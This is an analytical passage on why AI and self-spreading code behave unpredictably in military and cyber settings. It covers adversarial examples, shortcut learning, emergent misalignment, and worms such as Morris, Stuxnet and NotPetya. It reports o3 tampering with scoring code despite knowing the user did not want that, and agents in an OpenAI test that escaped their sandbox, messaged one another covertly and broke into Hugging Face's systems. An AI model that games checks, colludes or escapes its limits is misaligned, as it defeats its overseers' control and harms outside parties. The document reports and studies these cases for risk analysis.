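Wood accepts that explanations help designers and the engineers who investigate failures. Anthropic's experience supports this. An early version of one of its models sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Plain-English descriptions of the model's internal states helped researchers trace the problem to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A weapon's operator would benefit from such a discovery through a repaired fault or a warning about when not to use the weapon, rather than an explanation on a screen.

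*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood's later work with Andrew Rebera, recognises that without that help, users of an opaque autonomous system may be unable to set sensible limits on it, because they do not know which mistakes it could make or why. Wood is probably right that a soldier in combat has little use for an explanation, but the soldier still depends on someone having understood the weapon well enough beforehand to say where it should not be used.

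## How neural networks surprise their designers

Engineers choose a network's training examples and the measure of success, but training can produce any weights that score well. The network can therefore satisfy the measure in a way its designers didn't anticipate, and they may not notice until an unusual input, an opponent or further training exposes the problem.

### Confident labels for meaningless images

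An image-recognition network usually reports a percentage for each category, which people read as its confidence. The network first computes a raw score *s* for each of its *k* categories, then converts the scores with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + ... + e^(*s*ₖ))

An image classifier typically computes a score for each category and converts the scores to percentages that add up to 100. Scores of 10 for a tank, 4 for a tractor and 3 for a bus become 99.7, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent. A high percentage means only that one category scored far above the others, and the image can still be unlike anything in the training data.

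Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed how misleading a network's confidence scores can be. They searched for images that AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, would label with high confidence. Their program started from random pixels, altered some of them, ran the result through the network and kept the image with the highest confidence score so far for each category. After 20,000 rounds it had found images that looked like television static but that AlexNet labelled as familiar objects, some with at least 99.6 per cent confidence.

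When the program built images from separate pixels, only 45 of the 1,000 categories reached 99 per cent confidence, and the median was about 22 per cent. Building them from regular patterns instead raised the median to 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds, though people who did not know the label still could not recognise the object.

Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that such a network learns only the boundaries between categories. Photographs of lions occupy only a small part of the region on the "lion" side of a boundary. An image in that region but far from the boundary can get a very high confidence score without looking like a lion. A drone ordered to attack only when the score is above 99 per cent could therefore attack an object unlike anything in its training data.

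When the experimenters added a category for fooling images and retrained AlexNet, its median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. Retraining did not fix a small network that reads handwritten digits. Even after they had retrained it 15 times, their program still found meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet is now obsolete, but softmax is still the usual way to turn a network's scores into percentages.

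### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered and named this effect in image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each correctly labelled image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image and network they tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled all the altered versions "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals to a person.

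Small changes tailored to a neural network can cause far more errors than larger random ones. One digit-reading network misread every image after tailored changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. It misread only 5 per cent of images with random noise five times as large, so a tester who tried only noise would have thought the network robust. Five other networks misread between 2 and 29 per cent of the images tailored to the first.

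Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. An attacker raises each input by a small amount *ε* if its weight is positive and lowers it by *ε* if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the sum in the same direction, and the total shift is

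*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + ... + |*w*ₙ|) = *εmn*

where *m* is the average size of the weights. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the attacker shifts each by 0.01 and the weights average 0.01 in size, the sum moves by

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

A 1 per cent change in each pixel is hard to see, but together these changes can shift the sum by 1, which may be enough to change the label. If the attacker raised or lowered each pixel at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights all of size 0.01, the typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller. The two-input radar network described earlier is much less vulnerable to this attack, because moving both its inputs by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.015.

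To attack a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the calculation that training uses, but applied it to the pixels instead of the weights. They worked out how the error *J* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then moved every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raised the error:

*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*)

Here *η* is the list of changes and ∇ₓ*J* the list of slopes. This "fast gradient sign method" made one digit-reading network mislabel 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The changes were a quarter of the range from black to white, so they were visible, but people could still read the digits. For GoogLeNet, which labels photographs, changes of about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record were enough to alter the label.

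The derivation is exact for a weighted sum but only approximate for a deep network. If it fully explained the effect, an image and its altered version would normally lie in the same region, where the network follows a single linear formula, like one row of the radar network's table. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Large numbers of inputs are enough to make a simple model vulnerable, but theorists are still working out why deep networks are. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies this question for a type of network widely used on images.

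The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered images with the right labels to the training data. It cut the digit-reading network's error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4 per cent. Later methods have improved on this without solving the problem. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the best defended networks of 2024 labelled about 94 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. Their accuracy fell to about 74 per cent when an attacker could shift each pixel by 3 per cent of its range.

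### Fooling a camera with a real object

In these experiments the attacker edits an image file. An enemy normally can't edit the images inside a drone, so it has to change what the camera sees. The pattern must work from different angles and distances and in different light.

Around 2018, EFF, an American digital-rights group, published a white paper for militaries that gives the example of a model turtle whose shell markings made image-recognition software label it a rifle. The turtle's makers had optimised the pattern over many simulated views so that it would not depend on one camera position.

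*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that are likely to change the label a neural network gives to almost any photograph they are added to, so an attacker does not need a new pattern for each picture. The patterns also worked well on networks other than the ones they were made for. But they were digital and covered the whole image, which is easier than fooling a drone by painting part of a lorry.

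Physical attacks are therefore most likely to work against a known network at fairly close range. They are less likely to work against an unknown network on a fast-moving weapon, particularly one that also uses infrared or radar. Keeping a network secret offers limited protection, because an enemy who recovers an unencrypted computer, like the one reportedly found in the Zaporizhzhia drone, may be able to copy the network and try patterns on the copy.

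### Shortcuts in the training data

A network can also fail without an attacker because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but is not part of the object itself. If the background predicts the label as well as the object does, nothing in training favors the object. AlexNet may have learned to use water as evidence of a starfish, since the image that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for "starfish" contained both the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

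In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported on networks they had trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Much of the data came from two American hospital systems, and about 34 per cent of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other. The researchers found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and this alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

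Each network's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on X-rays from both hospital systems scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would have scored 0.86. On X-rays from a third system, the network's score dropped to about 0.82.

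The new X-rays from the original hospitals could not reveal the problem because they contained the same shortcut. An army would face a similar risk if most of its pictures of enemy launchers came from reconnaissance drones and most of its pictures of civilian lorries came from street cameras. A network could score very well by recognising the type of camera rather than the vehicle, and a test on pictures set aside from the same collection would not show this. The army would need to test the network on pictures of both vehicles from both types of camera, or from a source it had not used in training.

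### High scores by unintended means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error instead of from labeled examples. It tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Any gap between the score and what the designers wanted can lead to specification gaming. EFF's paper describes a simulated speedboat from 2016 that circled endlessly to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. In another game, an agent learned to get itself killed near the end of the first level because it could score more by repeating that level than by playing the second.

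In 2019, OpenAI got a more elaborate surprise from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders scored when none of them was in a seeker's line of sight, and the seekers scored otherwise. The seekers could not move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Both teams could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no points for doing so.

Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams developed a series of strategies and counterstrategies. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps in place, away from the shelter. The seekers responded by using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the shelter, a tactic the researchers called "box surfing". Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box and ramp before the seekers could move.

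The researchers had not known that box surfing was possible. Their simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the floor, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move the box too. In other versions of the game, hiders pushed ramps out of the arena through its walls. Engineers could fix each loophole once they had seen it, but the agents had found these loopholes by trying far more moves than any human tester could.

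Language models also do this. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with or exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. On a larger set, mostly of software tasks, the rate was below 1 per cent. In one case o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead altered the timer so that the program appeared fast. METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time, so it probably had not misunderstood the request.

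One difference between the two sets was that o3 could see the full scoring code in the first. A developer who had tested o3 only on the second set would have expected cheating to be rare, and would have underestimated its rate on the first set by a factor of about forty.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, a public Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. It could see the network's output for any position, but not its weights.

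The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. That worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers blocked it with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped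 only one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, yet the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developer began training it on positions with such rings, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, the researchers built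 a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
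| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers and the amount of search differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Some of the defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the program trained in nine rounds won 4 per cent when that program examined 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the attacker with a 65 per cent win rate against the December 2023 version won 27 per cent when that version examined 65,536 positions.

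Most of the new attacks still used rings. The exception in the table is the 91 per cent result, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, warned against reading much into the particular variant each attacker happened to find. Human players can easily handle the variants once someone has explained the idea, but KataGo still did not reliably recognise new ones after seeing many examples.

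Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one known attack takes little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But the attacks are hard to find. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They expect this to change the model's behavior mainly on the subject of those examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which they first made public in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security weakness.

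When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it did so as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and offered illegal advice. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers did not intend, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

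Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it either when the user had openly asked for such code, for instance for a lesson on security, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. The researchers suggest that training strengthened something like a general pattern of ill intent. Other work has found internal features, including one for a "toxic persona", that become more active after such training.

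The 20 per cent figure overstates how common the behaviour is across ordinary questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, showed it consistently, and both were among the largest.

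Later studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the strength of the effect, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and thirteen training datasets. It also warns that a single misalignment rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours, such as deception. Differences in which models the studies tested and how they measured the effect could explain the disagreement.

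Researchers also disagree about whether stopping the training early prevents the problem. Betley and colleagues thought it would not be a simple remedy, because the model they tracked kept improving at its task after misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few training steps. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task, and in the other two they could keep 75 and 87 per cent. They studied more models than Betley and colleagues did, but a developer using their approach has to test for misalignment throughout training to know when to stop.

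Other apparent fixes have proved less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length, which gave the models a shortcut. Once the experimenters matched the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three methods reduced misalignment, but some of it reappeared in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones.

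Filtering training data may not prevent a model from learning unwanted behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could also become misaligned, even though a person checking the sequences would have seen only ordinary numbers.

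Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse fewer requests and gets one that deceives its users. The original experiments give little support for this scenario, because models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. A closer parallel to the experiments would be a military cyber unit that trains a model on attack code without making the code's purpose clear in the examples.

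### What applies to a weapon's target recogniser

A target recogniser takes camera images and outputs labels and positions. It is the same kind of system as the networks in the image experiments, so overconfident labels and shortcuts are direct risks. Adversarial patterns are also a risk, though an enemy can only use patterns that can be painted on a real object. An enemy who only wants to hide a tank can use easier methods, such as netting. A pattern that makes a harmless object look like a target is more worrying, because it could cause an attack on civilians. EFF advised militaries to keep machine learning out of target selection until researchers understood adversarial attacks better and could defend against them.

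Specification gaming applies less directly. A recogniser that only labels images takes no actions, so it cannot do anything like riding a box over a wall. The risk arises when developers use trial and error to train a weapon's flight path, its search pattern or the coordination of a swarm. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Podar and Colijn, 2025) lists specification gaming among the general risks of autonomous weapons. That is too broad, because it includes drones whose only learned part is the recogniser.

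Go has fixed rules, and the attackers could play as many games as they wanted against an exact copy of KataGo, so their win rates can't be used to estimate how often a drone would fail. But an enemy who captured a drone could similarly run its network on a computer and test disguises against it. If every drone of that type carries the same network, a disguise that works against one will probably work against the rest.

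Emergent misalignment has so far appeared in language models, and there is no good evidence that anything similar happens in networks that only label vehicles. Retraining such a network on pictures of a new launcher may still make it worse at recognising an old one, but engineers can check for that by running the old tests again.

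## Why self-spreading code is hard to predict

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without further human action. Engineers who retrain a neural network still have it in front of them and can repeat their old tests. A worm's author loses that advantage on release, because most copies then run on machines the author has never seen. The number of copies can change from minute to minute, and some may be on computers with no internet connection, where a command to stop cannot reach them.

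The operator of a program on a single machine knows which machine to unplug. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that once copies have spread around the world, cutting one link or seizing one machine no longer stops them. They are writing about future AI weapons, but a simple worm poses the same problem. Suppose defenders clean 99.9 per cent of 100,000 infected computers but do not fix the weakness that let the worm in. The 100 remaining copies would pass 10,000 again after seven doublings.

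### How fast copies multiply

The simplest model of a worm's spread comes from the study of epidemics. New infections depend on how many machines are already infected and how many vulnerable ones remain:

new infections per hour = *g* × *I* × (*N* − *I*)/*N*

Here *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the total number of vulnerable machines, infected or not, and *g* is the initial growth rate. While *I* is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the number of infections doubles every 0.69/*g* hours.

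Suppose an attacker expects the number of machines infected by a worm to double every hour, and plans to stop it after 20 hours, when it will have spread from one machine to about a million (2²⁰). If the worm grows 10 per cent faster than expected, it doubles 22 times and infects four times as many machines, while if it grows 10 per cent slower, it doubles 18 times and infects a quarter as many. An error of 10 per cent either way therefore gives a sixteenfold range in the number infected, provided there are enough vulnerable machines.

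Few authors could estimate the growth rate that closely, because it depends on how many computers are switched on, how their owners have connected them and how well they have protected them. Chance also matters at the start. If the first copy takes three hours to find a second machine instead of one, everything that follows happens two hours later.

A worm's potential damage can also grow exponentially, unlike a gun's. If operators need 11 hours instead of 10 to stop a faulty gun that fires at a steady rate, it does 10 per cent more harm, but the same delay lets a worm that doubles every hour infect twice as many machines.

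### What ends the growth

Growth slows when most of the vulnerable machines are already infected. The table shows the model's forecast for a worm that starts on one machine, doubles every hour at first and can infect 100,000 machines.

| Hours after release | Infected at the expected rate | Infected if growth is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 15 | 24,700 | 48,100 |
| 24 | 99,400 | 99,900 |

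After 15 hours the forecast is wrong by a factor of almost two, but after a day it is nearly right. A worm's author who knows how many machines are vulnerable can therefore forecast the total number of infections better than how that number will grow over time. In 2004 the Witty worm, which infected only computers with one company's security products, reached about 12,000 machines in under an hour. A list of that company's customers would have been a better guide to the total than any estimate of the worm's speed.

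The total is harder to forecast if people intervene before the worm runs out of machines. If defenders stopped the worm in the table at hour 15, a growth rate 10 per cent higher than forecast would nearly double the total. A worm can also slow itself by clogging the network it travels on, or stop because of a rule in its code. On 19 July 2001 a version of the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, then stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to. An earlier, only slightly different version had spread slowly for days.

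### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security with a program that spread widely but used too little computing time to attract attention. The worm destroyed no files, but it overloaded computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres until many crashed or stopped responding.

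Morris underestimated how often the worm would try to reinfect the same computer. Before copying itself, the worm checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris feared that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. He expected these extra copies to be rare. Shutting down a computer also removed the worm, and most computers were shut down every week or two.

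The number of contacts a computer receives depends on how many copies are running elsewhere. Suppose each copy contacts every other vulnerable computer once a day. On a network of 11 infected computers, each receives two or three contacts in six hours and probably gains no extra copy. On a network of 2,001, each receives 500 contacts in that time and gains about 71 copies, not counting those caused by the new copies' own contacts. The growth model counts each infected computer once, so its total stops rising when every vulnerable computer is infected. Under Morris's rule, the load on each computer could keep rising after that point.

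The computer scientist Doug McIlroy argued that a small trial might have misled Robert Morris, in an exchange preserved in a message by Warner (2019). McIlroy believed that a computer rarely ran more than one copy of the worm at a time, whereas the court blamed multiple copies. Warner recalled that the worm contained code to prevent duplicates, but with bugs that a small test would probably have missed. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher quoted in Computerwoche's *Where Is Robert Morris Now*, said that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth". With better arithmetic, Morris would have seen the danger, but he would still have had to guess how often copies would contact each other.

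Morris also failed to stop the worm after releasing it. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. Many sites had disconnected their computers as protection, which also made it harder to send them repairs, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). University specialists still removed the worm from most sites within two days.

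Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. Newspapers reported 6,000. Someone had apparently taken an estimate that 10 per cent of MIT's machines were infected and applied it to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Cornell's commission could not confirm the newspapers' figure and concluded only that the total was "surely in the thousands", according to Comer's *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989).

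Estimates of the cost vary far more. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million. A computer security industry association estimated $96 million, which the commission called "grossly exaggerated".

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet spread between Windows computers in search of one particular arrangement of industrial equipment. It found that arrangement at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where it made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the program had to work there without instructions from its makers.

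Security researchers found Stuxnet in June 2010, at least a year after it began to spread. By 29 September it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran, according to the *Stuxnet Dossier* by the American security company Symantec. The infected computers had internet addresses in more than 155 countries.

Symantec counted only computers that contacted Stuxnet's control servers, so it missed machines without an internet connection, including the kind Stuxnet was built to reach. New infections in Iran seemed to stop on 22 August, but Symantec thought this was probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Network Information* explains that an earlier count of about 14,000 was too low because many computers in a company can share one internet address. The true total was probably above 100,000, by an unknown amount.

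Infection counts for individual countries also depend on who collects the data. Data from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, seemed to show more infections in India than in Iran. According to Tofino Security's *The Stuxnet Mystery Continues*, a Kaspersky speaker said this was because the company had very few customers in Iran.

Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, so researchers could trace its path in unusual detail. From 3,280 recovered copies, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. A version released in March 2010 caused 69 per cent of the 12,000. In May, an almost identical version compiled in April entered the same organisation as the March version but spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started on a computer in a less protected department, or that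 the recovered copies may be unrepresentative. If the first explanation is right, the starting computer affected the spread more than any difference in the code did.

The makers tried to limit the spread. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the program had an expiry date in June 2012. But a limit on each copy does not cap the total number of infections. If every infected computer passes the program on to three more, the tenth round alone adds 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, infections.

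Despite this spread, Stuxnet did little known damage outside Natanz. Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* (2010) reports that Siemens, which made the industrial software Stuxnet looked for, knew of 15 infected plants by late August 2010 and of no effect on production at any of them. Siemens had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers and could count only the cases they reported. Still, the lack of any known industrial accident elsewhere after 100,000 infections is good evidence that the targeting conditions worked.

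### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a far more destructive program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine. It reached its first victims through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. NotPetya scrambled the data on each computer and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their data. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Russia denies responsibility.

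NotPetya spread out of Ukraine through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg's history of the attack. That was enough for NotPetya to disable Maersk's computers around the world. Lorries queued outside ports because staff at the company's terminals could not tell which containers to release. Maersk rebuilt its network using records from a computer in Ghana, which had escaped infection only because a power cut had taken it offline.

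There is no reliable worldwide count of infections. Microsoft's first report listed more than 12,500 affected computers in Ukraine and infections in 64 other countries. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, several times Microsoft's figure for all of Ukraine. Microsoft could count only machines that reported to it, while Maersk may have reinstalled some that were never infected.

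The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, about $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to Greenberg. Six corporate losses that Greenberg listed, including those of Maersk and the American drug company Merck, add up to about $2.3 billion. The rest is much harder to check because it includes victims who did not publish their losses. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another worm of 2017, at more than $14 billion, but they also rely on Greenberg, so their figure does not independently confirm the $10 billion. They note that each program was only a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt.

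It is unclear whether NotPetya's makers expected it to spread beyond Ukraine. The Russian state oil company Rosneft reported an attack on the day of the outbreak, which suggests that the makers could not control where the code went or did not much care.

### Where code goes, what it does there and what follows

The makers of a worm can often predict what it will do on a particular kind of machine better than they can predict which machines it will reach. They can test its behavior by running it on a copy of the target. Symantec thought that Stuxnet's makers would have needed a replica of the industrial equipment to test their code. But nobody can replicate every office, laptop and USB drive a worm might pass through.

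Morris's worm is a partial exception, because its effect on each computer depended on how many other copies were running. A test on one computer could show what a single copy did but not the overload that many copies caused together.

The consequences for people who depend on an infected machine are even harder to foresee. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* notes that indirect effects usually matter more than direct ones in a cyberattack, while direct effects usually matter more in a physical attack. NotPetya's direct effect was to make the data unreadable on every computer it disabled. At Merck, this interrupted vaccine production, and the company had to borrow doses from an American government stockpile. At Nuance, a software company, it interrupted a service that hospitals used to transcribe doctors' dictation. A hospital could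 lose that service even if none of its own computers were infected.

Such links can put a well-protected company at considerable risk. Suppose a worm cannot infect a company's own computers but has a 2 per cent chance of disabling each of its 50 essential suppliers. If the suppliers fail independently, the chance that the company loses at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If a company's suppliers use the same software, a single failure can disable many of them together. The company is then more likely to lose no suppliers than if they failed independently, but it may also lose a dozen at once, along with the competitors that could have replaced them. Few companies know which software their suppliers use, let alone their suppliers' suppliers, and an attacker is unlikely to know more.

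Stuxnet is the best counterexample to the view that self-spreading code cannot be controlled. Its spread did little harm because the program checked its surroundings before it damaged anything. An article in War on the Rocks describes the worry that this spread showed such operations to be "difficult, if not impossible, to control", but makers may not need to control where a program spreads if they can control what it does. This is a strong argument about physical damage, and NotPetya does not refute it, because its makers built in no comparable restraint.

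Limiting Stuxnet's damage to its target took a lot of work, however. Symantec estimated that the project may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers, and the makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz. This kind of targeting also works best when the target is unusual. A program meant to disable ordinary office computers in one ministry would have fewer technical features to distinguish them from similar computers in a hospital.

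Stuxnet's makers could not contain every consequence either. Owners had to clean tens of thousands of computers that Stuxnet was never meant to damage. Its spread exposed a secret operation and gave other governments and criminals a working example to study. No check inside Stuxnet could have prevented retaliation. In 2012 a program called Shamoon erased data on computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, apparently as Iran's response.

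Careful design can make the direct damage from self-spreading code fairly predictable if the makers know the target well and test the conditions that trigger it. Stuxnet's conditions were fixed rules, which its makers could test repeatedly on the same equipment. Testing would have been harder if a language model had decided when those conditions were met.

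## AI agents in cyber operations

An AI agent uses a language model to choose commands. A controlling program runs each command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before choosing the next one. This loop can repeat thousands of times without a person reading any of the commands or results.

### How an agent differs from a scripted tool

A scripted security scanner runs a fixed set of checks on targets its operator has listed, so its developers can say in advance everything it might do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that nobody can do this for an agent. A document, password or error message it finds can change its next step, so its behaviour depends on things the operator has never seen. Agents also take less skill to use than older tools did, and a less skilled user is probably worse at foreseeing what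 will happen.

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can also differ. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an agent faces 20 decisions and at each one picks the likelier of two commands 90 per cent of the time. Two runs agree on any one decision with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all 20 with probability

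0.82²⁰ ≈ 2 per cent.

Many of these differences between runs are harmless, because an agent can reach the same result in several ways. But an operator who has watched one successful run has seen only one of those ways.

### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is

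0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

Both assumptions often fail. In a test described below, one Claude model took 1,881 actions, although the same formula gives it a chance of about six in a billion of getting that far without a mistake. Many of its attempts failed, but each time it tried something else. An agent that repairs nine out of ten mistakes in effect has 99.9 per cent reliability per step, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps to 90 per cent.

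Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent carries out ten runs of 100 steps each. It misunderstands its task in one run and gets about ten steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average accuracy is still 99 per cent per step. An agent with the same average but independent errors would make at least one mistake in about 63 per cent of its runs, rather than 10 per cent, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two.

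Anthropic found direct evidence of such clustering when it replayed parts of the same Claude run. When researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before the model's next action, the model immediately stopped its out-of-scope activity in 90 per cent of replays. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue in the same direction.

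### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The testers had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. They expected the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, apart from a shared service for installing software.

The agents turned that service into a message board, reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety,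 and spent six days at OpenAI.

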